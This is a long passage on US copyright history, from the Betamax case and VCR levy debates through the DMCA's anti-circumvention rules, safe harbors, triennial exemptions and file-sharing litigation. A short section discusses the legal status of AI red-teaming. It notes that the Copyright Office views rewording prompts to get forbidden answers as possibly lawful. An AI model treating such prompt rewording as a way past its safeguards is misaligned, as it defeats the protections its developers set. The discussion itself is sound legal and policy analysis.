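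The majority also held that time-shifting was fair use even when the copyright owner objected. It was private and noncommercial, and viewers had already been invited to watch the whole program for free. The studios therefore had to show a meaningful likelihood of harm, and their evidence was poor. They admitted they had suffered no harm so far, and their experts conceded that time-shifting without keeping the tapes would do "not a great deal of harm." In Sony's survey, more than 80 percent of recorder owners watched at least as much regular television as before.

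The later success of home video makes Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent look weaker than it is. Both sides' surveys found that the average owner had between 25 and 32 tapes, and in the studios' survey at least 40 percent had a library of more than ten. Blackmun thought that when a use adds nothing new for the public, a copyright owner should have to prove only a reasonable possibility of harm, because nobody can yet measure the effects of a new technology. He also argued that people who paid for recorders and tapes would probably pay something for the programs, so the studios had lost a market even if their other income was unaffected.

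The justices disagreed largely about who should bear the risk while a new technology's effects were unknown. Blackmun's rule would have let rights owners collect money from a technology before anyone knew whether it hurt them, while the majority's rule might make them wait until the harm was hard to undo. The majority had the stronger argument on the trial evidence, but the trial concerned free broadcasts and did not cover pay television or tape swapping. The ruling also did not clearly settle whether people could build permanent libraries of recordings.

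The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for users' rights, credits the decision with decades of innovation. It argues that Hollywood would otherwise have had a veto over any tool that people could use to infringe copyright. "Veto" is a bit strong, since the appeals court had suggested a royalty, but a small company would have had good reason not to build a machine if it could owe damages for every customer's copying. Later courts had to decide how far the rule protected file-sharing services and internet providers.

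### The levy that Congress did not pass

The appeals court's 1981 decision implied that millions of Americans were breaking the law by taping television at home. Within two days, Senator Dennis DeConcini and Representative Stanford Parris introduced bills to legalize private taping. *Copyright Law* (Wallace, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the bills that followed. In December, Senator Charles Mathias proposed legalizing home taping but charging manufacturers a levy on every recorder and blank videotape. Representative Don Edwards introduced a similar measure in the House, and in March 1982 both men extended their proposals to audio taping. The Copyright Royalty Tribunal, which already handled cable royalties, would set the rates and divide the proceeds.

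By then the dispute was about payment, and nobody in Congress was trying to ban home taping. Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, supported the Edwards bill as a compromise. His April 1982 testimony is famous for its warnings about the VCR. He predicted that the industry would "bleed and bleed and hemorrhage" and said the VCR was to the film producer and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone." Conversable Economist's blog post *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) reprints long passages of the testimony.

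Valenti started with a survey in which 250 households had recorded 93 movies in three days, and assumed they kept 56 of them. Across 2.4 million households with VCRs, he said, that came to 6,537,216 movies a year, worth $3.2 billion at $50 each. The printed count is too low by a factor of ten. The survey figures give about 65 million movies, which would be worth roughly $3.2 billion. That is about 27 movies per household, which would have cost the average owner more than $1,300 a year to buy. Very few families would have spent that much, so the $3.2 billion, which was the retail price of the copies, was almost useless as an estimate of lost sales.

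The coalition for the levy included record companies, music publishers, songwriters, film directors and the stagehands' union. CBS (1982), which owned a record company and a television network, argued in a letter that home taping cut off the royalties that gave creative people their incentive. Electronics companies and retailers financed the opposing Home Recording Rights Coalition. Its lawyer, Charles Ferris, said that taping widened access to programs and had not hurt their owners. The chairman of the advertising agency McCann-Erickson testified that most people would not cut out the commercials and that advertisers would keep paying for audiences that included people who taped.

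The Justice Department was sympathetic to the levy in principle. In *Legislation on Compensation to Copyright Owners for Home Video and Audio Recording*, Assistant Attorney General Rose (1982) testified that ordinary licensing would not work. Detecting what people taped at home would be "impractical, if not Orwellian." Manufacturers could not control which works their customers recorded, so a single owner who refused a license might stop the sale of all recorders. That left compulsory payment. But a levy would also fall on people who recorded their own children, and it was unclear how to divide the money according to what people had copied, a difficulty that proposals for AI levies share. Rose recommended a levy on blank audio tape, where he thought the harm was substantial, and more study of video, where he found the evidence ambiguous.

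Voters were also a problem for the studios. Wallace put the number of recorders at about 3 million, or nearly 7,000 for each congressional district. The owners had each bought an expensive machine, a court had just called their use of it illegal, and manufacturers had the money to organize them. They were therefore less likely to stay quiet than Olson's theory would predict for such a large, scattered group. A lobbying paper for the exemption bills, now at the Reagan Library, warned that a royalty tax would be a "political hot potato" and claimed that Universal's parent company meant to identify every VCR owner.

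The constituency of VCR owners also grew faster than almost anyone expected. Valenti cited a Japanese forecast that 30 to 35 million American homes would have VCRs by 1990, and told Congress that two-thirds of households would still not have one. By 1990 about 63 million homes had one, more than two-thirds of those with a television.

Neither side got its bill, because copyright owners blocked a free exemption and the electronics industry blocked a levy, much as broadcasters and songwriters had blocked each other between the wars. Mathias and Edwards tried again in 1983, proposing royalties that the industries would negotiate, with an arbitrator to set them if negotiations failed. Edwards said that copyright owners should not have to prove economic harm. The Supreme Court then gave VCR owners most of what they wanted, and the studios would have had to persuade Congress to take it away.

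Rights owners had some success on rental. Under the "first sale" rule, anyone who buys a copy may generally rent it out, so a video shop had to pay the studio only the price of the cassette. The Edwards bill would have required permission to rent out records or films. Patry records that Congress restricted the commercial rental of records in 1984, prompted by the arrival of compact discs, but left video rental alone. Few American shops rented records at the time, whereas video shops already had customers all over the country.

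The disaster that Valenti predicted did not happen. According to Film Fetish, a film website, consumers spent $4.4 billion buying and renting videotapes in 1986, compared with $3.8 billion at movie theaters. Shops kept the rental fees and part of the sale price, but a business that had barely existed ten years earlier was now a major source of income for the studios. Most of the money came from prerecorded cassettes, so home recording may still have cost the studios money, but the machine they had tried to stop created a market they could not have had without it.

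### Whether audio taping displaced sales

Copyhype collects examples from 2004 to 2011 of people quoting Valenti against rights owners, and makes a fair reply. It argues that Sousa and Valenti objected to unpaid use of creative work, not to technology. That is largely true of what Valenti asked Congress for, although the studios had asked the trial court to stop VCR sales. Copyhype adds that copyright law usually adapted and everyone then prospered, and gives piano rolls, radio and cable as examples. It leaves out the VCR, which the studios prospered after even though Congress gave them no levy.

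Still, one lobbyist's bad forecast about films is weak evidence about music. People usually watched a taped program once, but they taped an album to keep it, and a copy of a friend's record could easily replace a purchase. Rose reported that annual shipments of records and prerecorded tapes fell from 726 million to 594 million between 1978 and 1981, while annual sales of blank cassettes had risen from 125 million to 228 million since 1971. He also cited surveys by Warner and CBS, and testimony by Alan Greenspan, the future chairman of the Federal Reserve, as evidence that many tapers would otherwise have bought the music.

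The sales figures are weaker evidence than they look. Blank tape sales grew by an average of only about 6 percent a year over that decade, and for most of it record sales were growing too. A recession also began in 1980. Warner and CBS owned record companies, so they had an interest in what their surveys found. But the slump was real, and Rosenblatt and Singer calculate that the industry's inflation-adjusted revenue did not pass its 1978 peak until the best years of the compact disc in the late 1990s. They also note that prerecorded cassettes earned more than vinyl from 1984, so the format that made copying easy became the industry's main product for several years.

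To get better evidence, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, surveyed about 1,500 people aged ten and over for its report *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989). Around four in ten had taped recorded music in the previous year, about twice the share that the Copyright Royalty Tribunal had found a decade earlier. People who taped also bought more recordings than those who did not.

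That last finding, which opponents of a levy liked, does not show that taping increased sales. People who love music are likely to both tape more and buy more, so the effect of taping depends on what the same people would have bought if they could not tape. Taping a record one already owned, to play it in the car, probably displaced little, while taping a friend's copy could displace a sale. The agency's economic analysis suggested that, in the short run, a ban on taping would harm consumers more than it would benefit record companies. It could not determine the long-run effect on how much music people made. Audio taping probably displaced some sales, but nobody knew how many.

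### The Audio Home Recording Act

Digital audio tape, which Sony introduced in 1987, gave the record companies a new argument. A copy of an analog cassette sounds worse than the cassette it was made from, but a digital copy, even a copy of a copy, can be as good as the original. In 1989 the record companies and electronics manufacturers agreed on a technical limit to copying. The agreement included no royalties, so songwriters and music publishers, who had the most to lose, opposed it. The songwriter Sammy Cahn and several publishers sued Sony in 1990, and the settlement the next year led to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

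Every digital audio recorder that the Act covered had to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. The system allowed any number of copies from an original compact disc, but it marked each one with a code, recorded with the music, that prevented these recorders from copying it again.

Manufacturers and importers also had to pay a royalty of 2 percent of the wholesale price of each recorder and 3 percent of the price of blank digital media. A recorder that cost $300 wholesale carried a royalty of $6. The minimum per recorder was $1 and the usual maximum was $8. The record companies had wanted far more. Rosenblatt and Singer describe levy proposals from the 1980s of up to 25 percent of a tape recorder's wholesale price.

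Patry explains that the Act put two-thirds of the money into a fund for sound recordings, which paid 60 percent to record companies and 40 percent to featured performers. The other third went to music publishers and songwriters in equal shares. Out of every $100, record companies therefore received about $40, performers $27, and publishers and songwriters $17 each, before a small deduction for session musicians and backing singers. The Act gave performers a statutory share even though they still earned nothing from American radio.

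In return, rights owners gave up the right to sue consumers for taping music noncommercially on devices the Act covered, or to sue the companies that sold those devices. The immunity included ordinary analog cassettes, on which nobody paid a levy. The bargain looked fairly balanced, since consumers got legal certainty, manufacturers could sell their machines, and songwriters and performers got some money.

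The computer industry, however, had obtained an exemption. The Act covered only machines whose recording function was designed or marketed primarily for making private audio copies, which left out general-purpose computers. Its definition of a "digital musical recording" also excluded any object that contained computer programs, other than ones incidental to the music, and so left out hard drives, which hold many such programs. The exemption probably seemed harmless in 1992, because few people kept music on a computer. One odd result was that a blank disc sold for recording music carried a royalty, while an almost identical disc sold for data did not.

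In 1998 Diamond Multimedia introduced the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music as MP3s, compressed files that users copied from a computer. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued, arguing that the Rio was a digital audio recorder without the required copy controls and that Diamond owed royalties. The trial judge refused to stop sales, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* (1999).

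The appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio. The Act applied only to devices that could copy a digital musical recording, either directly or from a transmission. The Rio could copy only from a computer's hard drive, which did not meet the Act's definition of a digital musical recording. The trial judge had objected that any manufacturer could then escape the Act by passing music through a computer first. The appeals court replied that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole." It also compared moving one's own music to a portable player with time-shifting a television program.

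Digital audio tape never became popular with consumers, and computers took over most of the copying that Congress had expected special recorders to do. The Act remains in force but covers very little. This fits Litman's account of negotiated copyright laws quite well, except that the computer industry was strong enough to keep itself out of the bargain rather than simply being absent from it. Its exemption turned out to matter more than the rules. The exemption also disadvantaged users, because the Act's immunity for home copying applied only to the devices and media it covered. People who copied music with a computer had to rely on fair use. The file-sharing service Napster opened in June 1999, the same month as the *Diamond* decision.

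## The Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the ban on breaking digital locks, 1993–2026

The Audio Home Recording Act was only months old when the Clinton administration began to worry about digital copying on a larger scale, because a computer on the internet could send perfect copies to strangers all over the world. In 1993 the administration set up a working group on copyright under Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents and trademarks. Lehman had been counsel to Kastenmeier's copyright subcommittee and later a lawyer for software companies. In its final report, published in September 1995 and known as the White Paper, the group sided with copyright owners on nearly every disputed question.

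### From Washington to Geneva and back

A computer has to copy a document into its memory to display it. Lehman's group treated that temporary copy as a reproduction, so reading something on a screen could require the copyright owner's permission. Copyright had never before let owners control whether or when people read their works, as Litman (2006) points out in *Digital Copyright*. Treating temporary copies as reproductions also threatened internet providers, whose machines copied everything that passed through them. Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor, recalled in a talk transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026) that the White Paper treated online services as strictly liable for their users' infringements, even those they knew nothing about. The group also wanted to ban devices whose primary purpose or effect was to defeat copy protection.

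The case for making providers liable was reasonable. They earned money from the traffic, and they could identify a customer and close the account, while a record company saw only a user name. But a telephone company could not inspect every message it carried, and because statutory damages applied to each work infringed, one careless customer might have cost it more than it earned from thousands of honest ones.

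Bills based on the White Paper were introduced in both houses of Congress in late 1995. Telephone companies, online services, electronics manufacturers, libraries and teachers opposed them. Peter Jaszi, a law professor, helped organize many of these opponents into the Digital Future Coalition. Litman also joined, and writes that it gave her something constructive to do with her "outrage", so her account of these years is a participant's. Talks between copyright owners and internet providers failed in 1996, and the bills did not pass.

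Lehman had meanwhile taken similar proposals to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers copyright treaties. WIPO's members met in Geneva in December 1996 to negotiate new treaties. The draft copyright treaty covered temporary copies and included a ban on circumvention devices much like the White Paper's. The American opponents also sent lobbyists to Geneva and found allies among other countries' delegates. The conference dropped the clause on temporary copies and replaced the device ban with a duty to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against circumvention. According to Samuelson, the US delegation also failed to win support there for strict liability for online services.

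Even this weaker treaty let the copyright owners tell Congress that it had to pass a law on digital locks. But the treaty concerns locks that restrict uses neither the author nor the law permits, so a country could probably comply by banning only circumvention done to infringe copyright. Representatives Rick Boucher and Tom Campbell proposed roughly such a ban in November 1997. Congress went much further than the treaty required, and the United States then wrote detailed versions of its own rules into trade agreements with Singapore, Chile and Australia. Those agreements now give defenders of the law another argument against changing it.

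### What each group got in 1998

The telephone and internet companies did best among the opponents. They had enough money and allies in Congress to hold up the treaty bill, and they wanted protection from liability for what their customers did. Copyright owners agreed to this in negotiations in early 1998, and in return the companies accepted a duty to remove infringing material after a complaint. The Senate passed the bill in May by 99 votes to 0. Samuelson calls the result a "grand compromise" in which copyright owners got broad rules against tampering with locks and online services got safe harbors.

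Studios and record labels had wanted the ban on circumvention most of all, and they got it with few limits. Electronics manufacturers wanted assurance that the ban would not cover ordinary recorders and computers. Congress dropped the word "effect" from the test for illegal devices and added that manufacturers need not design their products to respond to any particular lock. The one exception was that new analog VCRs had to obey a copy-control signal that studios already put on their cassettes.

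Libraries and schools had supported the Boucher–Campbell approach but got much less. A nonprofit library may break a lock to decide whether to buy a work, but this exception is of little use because libraries rarely need to do so. Universities received some extra protection when they act as internet providers. Security researchers got exceptions for studying encryption and testing computers, but with conditions. For example, an encryption researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, sometimes from the company whose mistakes the research would expose.

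The House Commerce Committee, which feared that locks would turn free uses into paid ones, also won a process for granting temporary exemptions. It wanted the Commerce Department to run the process, but the final bill gave the job to the Librarian of Congress, who would act on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. The Register's office dealt mostly with copyright owners. President Clinton signed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) on October 28, 1998.

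The outcome closely fits Litman's theory of negotiated statutes. Groups that could block the bill received general protection, while those that could only object received narrow exceptions or a procedure. Litman's judgment that copyright owners won in 1998 is right about locks but too simple for the Act as a whole, because the safe harbors later protected companies that grew far larger than any film studio.

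### The ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the copyright statute covers technological protection measures, the digital locks on works. An access control, such as a password or encryption, restricts who can open or play a work. A copy control lets people use the work but stops them from copying it. The law bans breaking access controls. It also bans making, selling or otherwise supplying tools that break either kind of control. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily to break a control, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for breaking controls.

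Congress did not ban the act of breaking a copy control, reasoning that the copying might be fair use. In practice this freedom is small. The encryption on a DVD controls both access and copying, so anyone who removes it to copy the disc also breaks an access control. A person who may lawfully break a copy control still has to build the tool, because nobody may sell it.

Suppose a film professor wants to show a class thirty seconds from each of ten movies. Copying the clips may well be fair use, but decrypting the discs is a separate violation. Section 1201 preserves fair use and other defenses "to copyright infringement", and courts have generally read those words literally, so fair use is generally no defense to circumvention. The professor therefore needs one of the exceptions in the statute or a temporary exemption. The law firm guide *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway*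 (2026) treats copying the work and getting past the lock as separate questions.

A court may award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device. Someone who sold 10,000 copies of a decryption program could owe between $2 million and $25 million without any proof that a buyer had infringed. Willfully violating the ban for profit is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offense.

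### The four safe harbors

Section 512 protects internet companies from damages for copyright infringement through four safe harbors. The first covers carrying data, as a broadband provider does. The second covers caching, the temporary storage of popular material to speed up delivery. The third covers storing material for users, as web hosts and, later, video sites do. The fourth covers search engines and links.

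Under the DMCA's rules for storage, a copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work, says where the infringing copy is, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The host must then remove the copy "expeditiously" or lose its protection from liability. A host that loses this protection has not necessarily broken the law, but it must defend itself under the ordinary rules. The user can send a counter-notice, and the host may put the material back after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has sued. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice can owe damages.

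A host can also lose the shield without receiving a notice if it knows of specific infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement apparent, and leaves the material up. It also loses the shield if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. But the statute does not require hosts to monitor their services or search for infringement. Carriers have no takedown duty because they do not keep the material.

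To qualify for any of the four safe harbors, a service must have a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances". Congress defined neither phrase, leaving open whether a repeat infringer is someone a court has found liable or someone a company has complained about several times. The difference matters to a family sharing one connection. Courts worked out these rules over the next quarter century in cases about video sites and broadband providers.

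The exchange was very valuable to providers because a start-up could accept uploads from the public without checking each one in advance, which strict liability would have made almost impossible. Copyright owners could get a file removed in days without hiring a lawyer to sue. But they had to find the copies themselves, which is much harder for a songwriter with no staff than for a record label.

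### DVDs, toner and garage doors

The first big case over section 1201 was about DVD encryption, the kind of lock Congress had meant the law to protect. The studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System and licensed the keys only to manufacturers that accepted their conditions, including limits on copying and codes that stopped discs bought in one region from playing in another. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped release DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Its defenders said people needed it to watch their own discs on computers running Linux, for which no licensed player existed.

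Eight studios sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted the program. A federal judge in New York ordered the magazine to remove it and to stop linking to other copies, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It said that fair use did not guarantee anyone the right to copy by the best available method, and that a critic could still point a camera at the television.

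The ruling gave the studios back part of what they had lost in the Betamax case, because a DVD copier could be illegal even if it had as many lawful uses as a VCR. Manufacturers needed the studios' keys, so the studios also gained a say in what a DVD player could do, which they had never had with the VCR. Congress had promised manufacturers that they need not respond to any lock, but that promise helps little if the machine cannot play the disc without a license.

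Security researchers faced legal trouble under the law at about the same time. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and several colleagues withdrew a conference paper on the weaknesses of a music-protection system after the record industry warned of legal action. The industry denied that it had meant to sue, and the researchers presented the paper later that year. In July 2001 the FBI arrested a Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov, after a talk in Las Vegas, because his employer sold software that removed the locks from Adobe e-books. Prosecutors dropped the case against Sklyarov in exchange for his cooperation, and a jury acquitted his employer.

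Other companies tried to use section 1201 to protect things that were barely copyrighted works. Lexmark put a chip in its toner cartridges that had to authenticate the cartridge before the printer would work. Static Control sold chips that let rival cartridges work too, and Lexmark argued that these chips broke a lock on its printer software. Lexmark won a court order against Static Control in 2003 but lost it on appeal the next year. The appeals court held that Lexmark's chip did not control access to the printer program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program straight from its memory.

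Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, sued Skylink for selling a universal remote control and also lost in 2004, on broader grounds. The Federal Circuit appeals court held that circumvention violates section 1201 only if it has a reasonable connection to copyright infringement, and opening one's own garage has none. In 2010, the appeals court for the western states rejected that requirement in a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. Its reading follows the words of the statute more closely, though the Chamberlain rule makes more sense as policy. Because the courts disagree, the outcome of a suit may depend on where the parties are.

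Congress had meant to protect films and music, but manufacturers of other products soon saw that they could put a lock on almost anything containing software. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on exemptions, complained in a letter to the Copyright Office that the record was "replete with examples" of companies using locks for purposes unrelated to copyright (NTIA 2024). Manufacturers had hindered independent repair, software vendors had resisted research into their products' flaws, and media companies had tried to suppress criticism. Since 2025, some copyright owners have also brought section 1201 claims against companies that collect online material for AI.

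### Whether locks made digital markets possible

The content industries' best argument is that locks let them offer more than one price. A studio can rent a film for $4 and sell it for $20 only if renters cannot easily keep it. A subscription service that offers thousands of films a month depends even more on customers not being able to keep them. Even a breakable lock works if it makes copying too inconvenient for most customers, but a decryption button on every television would remove that inconvenience.

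This also explains why the industry cared so much about tools. A law that banned circumvention only for infringing purposes would be hard to enforce, because nobody can see what people do at home, and a program that decrypts a film for a teacher also decrypts it for a pirate. The comparison with patent law in *Sony* does not answer that worry very well, because a VCR had uses that threatened nobody, whereas a program that removes the lock from a rented film can always let the renter keep it.

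The history of the DVD only partly supports the argument. DVD players went on sale in the United States in March 1997, a year and a half before Congress passed the DMCA and more than three years before the ban on breaking access controls took effect. The studios may have expected the law, but they did not wait for it. DeCSS then spread across the internet despite the court order, and DVD sales kept growing for years. Music also sold without locks. Compact discs had none, and American download revenue grew for about three more years after Apple and the record companies removed locks from song downloads in 2009. Music subscriptions still use locks, though.

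Digital locks probably helped create rental and subscription markets. It is much harder to tell how much the law added, because encryption, contracts and ordinary copyright would have existed without it, and treaties spread similar laws so widely that there are few good comparisons. A ban on selling tools for unlocking films seems defensible on this evidence. Punishing someone who unlocks a work they own for a lawful purpose seems to protect very little revenue. The Copyright Office viewed the law more favorably. Its 2017 study found the basic structure of section 1201 sound but recommended wider permanent exceptions, including for repair and security research. Congress has not enacted them.

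### Asking permission every three years

People who need to break a lock for a lawful use can ask for an exemption. They must show that the ban is hurting, or is likely to hurt, noninfringing uses of a particular class of works. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, the evidence must show that harm is more likely than not over the next three years. The Register weighs the effects on the availability of works, preservation, education, criticism, research, and the market for the works. Opponents can respond, and there are hearings. The Register also consults NTIA before making a recommendation, which the Librarian usually follows.

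Each exemption expires after three years, so blind readers repeatedly had to defend the right to have software read e-books aloud. Since the 2018 cycle, the U.S. Copyright Office has renewed uncontested exemptions through a short petition, which removed much of the wasted effort. According to the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), there were two exemptions after the first cycle and more than two dozen in 2024. The table gives examples from each.

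| Cycle | Examples of new or wider exemptions | Examples of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Lists of sites blocked by web filters; works with broken or obsolete locks | DVDs in general |
| 2003 | E-books that block read-aloud software; obsolete video games | Playing DVDs on Linux or from other regions |
| 2006 | Switching phones to another network; clips for film classes | Copying DVDs to other devices |
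| 2010 | Unapproved apps on phones; clips for documentaries | Watching streamed video on unsupported devices |
| 2012 | Research on captioning films | Switching newly bought phones to another network |
| 2015 | Vehicle repair by owners; broader security research | Unapproved software on game consoles |
| 2018 | Repair of phones and home appliances | Repair of game consoles |
| 2021 | Academic text and data mining; medical device repair | Repair of industrial equipment |
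| 2024 | Repair of commercial food equipment; access to vehicle data | AI trustworthiness research; repair of industrial equipment |

The 2012 refusal to renew the exemption for unlocking phones led to a rare public protest. More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress restored the exemption. It helped that phone owners, like VCR owners in the 1980s, already owned the machine and had a specific complaint, and that restoring the exemption did not harm the film and music companies.

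The Librarian can exempt people who break digital locks but has no power to exempt the tools for doing so, which seriously limits the exemptions. For example, a farmer may be allowed to repair a tractor's software, but nobody can legally sell the farmer a program to do it. Large organizations can sometimes build their own tools, so the exemption process helps them more than it helps individuals.

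### Research on AI systems

In the 2024 cycle, researchers asked for an exemption to test the "trustworthiness" of AI models. The request included research on biased, sexually explicit and copyright-infringing outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The security exemption, which the Librarian first granted in its broad form in 2015, covers finding flaws that let attackers in, but it does not clearly cover testing whether a model discriminates or produces dangerous or infringing material.

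The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that lobbies for security research, listed barriers unlike the encryption on a DVD: filters that block certain prompts, limits on how often an account can use a model, and restrictions on seeing its outputs. Academic researchers supported the request, as did HackerOne, which organizes paid testing of computer systems and so had a commercial interest. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support, arguing that research into bias was essential to public safety (quoted in Cohen, *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*). The film, music and game industries sent a representative to the hearing, as did the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

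Register Shira Perlmutter recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. Perlmutter agreed that the research was important, but concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. NTIA disagreed with the recommendation. Perlmutter was surely right about one part of the problem, because an AI company can close a researcher's account under its terms of service, and a copyright exemption would not prevent that.

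In its refusal, the Office also took the view that several common research techniques do not break the law, as Alger (2024) reported in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*. Rewording a prompt to get a forbidden answer, for instance, may not count as circumvention, in which case it needs no exemption. But the Office's opinion does not prevent lawsuits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption to test a model for something other than security probably remains illegal. The legal risk is therefore greatest for independent researchers who need to look inside a locked system and have no agreement with its owner.

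Academics who use AI to study books and films have done better. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the text and data mining exemptions let university researchers break locks to build collections for computer analysis if they obtained the works legally and keep them secure. These exemptions became the main AI issue in the Office's October 2026 notice for the current cycle. In reply to the Association of American Publishers, the Office confirmed that the exemption permits breaking locks "to compile AI model training data sets", according to Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026). Only researchers at nonprofit institutions qualify, so commercial AI companies cannot use it. The exemption also removes liability only for breaking the lock and does not settle whether a particular act of training is fair use.

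### Hospitals and the 2027 cycle

The Office received 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions in the current cycle, which will produce rules for October 2027 to October 2030, compared with 11 in 2023. Gayed lists captioning, playing discs, and removing smart-TV software that tracks what people watch among the proposals. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of December 7, 2026 for the first supporting comments and February 22, 2027 for opposing comments. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full process again.

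Hospitals and independent repair companies won the exemption for medical device repair in 2021. Manufacturers had argued that authorized repair was adequate and that outsiders could endanger patients or create security risks, and they then challenged the rule in court. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that they could sue, but upheld the exemption on September 1, 2026. According to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026), the judges found it reasonable to conclude that accessing a device's software to repair it was likely fair use.

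Eight weeks later the manufacturers were disputing the exemption again. AdvaMed, their trade association, submitted sworn statements that diagnostic software and manuals are separate works with separate locks, and that manufacturers license them separately from the machine. The argument is clever because it gives them a licensing market for repair that an exemption could harm. It also accurately describes their business, in which a hospital buys a scanner and then pays the manufacturer again for the means to fix it. Patient safety is a serious concern, but copyright law is a poor way to protect it because the ban on breaking locks doesn't distinguish competent technicians from dangerous ones.

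The trade associations for films, music and video games also opposed the renewal, although their industries have little to do with hospital scanners. They presumably worry that a broad reading of fair use in repair cases would later help people who want to unlock games and films.

The process for granting exemptions may also change. In June 2026 the House passed a bill by voice vote that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the Register and make the Register a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation. Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that the bill would make an already influential office more political and weaken the few checks on it. One check is the Librarian's power to reject the Register's recommendations on exemptions. Librarians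 have seldom used it, but in 2010 the Librarian kept an exemption that let blind people use read-aloud software with locked e-books, although the Register had recommended ending it.

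## File sharing, video platforms and site blocking, 1999–2026

Napster let people copy songs from one another's computers for free. Its software sent the names of each user's music files to a central index. When someone picked a song from the index, the file went directly between the two users' computers, so Napster never stored any music. The major record companies sued in December 1999, six months after the service opened. Napster relied on the Betamax decision, because people could also use its software to share music lawfully.

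### Napster and Grokster

Napster lost in a federal appeals court in 2001, mainly because of its index of shared songs. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes two grounds for the ruling. Napster could be liable for contributory infringement if it knew that specific infringing files were on its system and did nothing about them. It could also be vicariously liable because it could search its index for infringing songs and bar the people who shared them. Sony had no such knowledge or power after a customer bought a Betamax. Napster told the trial judge that it could block 99.4 percent of the infringing material the record companies had identified. According to law professor Lawrence Lessig in *Free Culture* (2004), the judge replied that this was not good enough. The service shut down in July 2001.

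Grokster and StreamCast offered file-sharing software that used no central index. Grokster's program kept the index on some users' computers, while StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed each search from one computer to the next. Neither company could control what people did with the software once they had it. An appeals court held that distributing the software was lawful under the Betamax rule, although an expert for the studios and labels estimated that nearly 90 percent of the files on offer were copyrighted.

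The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2005. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, even if the product has lawful uses. The Court pointed out that both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, that neither had tried to develop a filter, and that their advertising income grew with the amount of copying. It added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

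This rule, called inducement, kept the Betamax defense for companies that did not intend to promote infringement. An honest start-up could not know how a jury would read a careless email, though, and a cynical company could try to avoid liability by telling its staff to watch what they wrote. The justices also disagreed about how much of the Betamax rule was left. Three thought Grokster might have lost even without evidence of intent, three thought the Betamax rule would have protected it, and three did not say.

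The record companies also took legal action against about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who fought her case, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. The campaign was unpopular and did not stop file sharing, which helps explain why the labels went back to suing companies.

### YouTube and the rule of specific knowledge

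YouTube, unlike Napster, stored its users' files, so it could claim the safe harbor for hosts. Viacom, which owned MTV, Comedy Central and the Paramount film studio, sued YouTube in 2007 for more than $1 billion over tens of thousands of clips. YouTube's staff had been well aware, in general, that the site carried copyrighted material. By one internal estimate, such material made up 75 to 80 percent of the video people streamed.

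In 2012 a federal appeals court held that a host did not lose its safe harbor through general awareness of this kind. It had to know about specific infringing clips. Ochoa explains that if a general suspicion were enough, a host would have to search for infringement, which the Act does not require. For a similar reason, the "right and ability to control" infringement had to mean more than being able to delete a file. The appeals court sent the case back because some emails suggested that employees had known about particular clips. Viacom could not show which of the clips in its lawsuit YouTube had known about, and it lost again in 2013. The companies settled the next year.

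Viacom's complaint about this rule was fair, because the rule rewards a host for not looking for infringement. The copyright owner also has to find the same clip again each time another user uploads it. YouTube's best reply was that a host often cannot tell whether an uploader has permission. According to YouTube, Viacom's own marketing agencies had secretly uploaded clips to promote its shows, and Viacom had then mistakenly demanded the removal of some of them.

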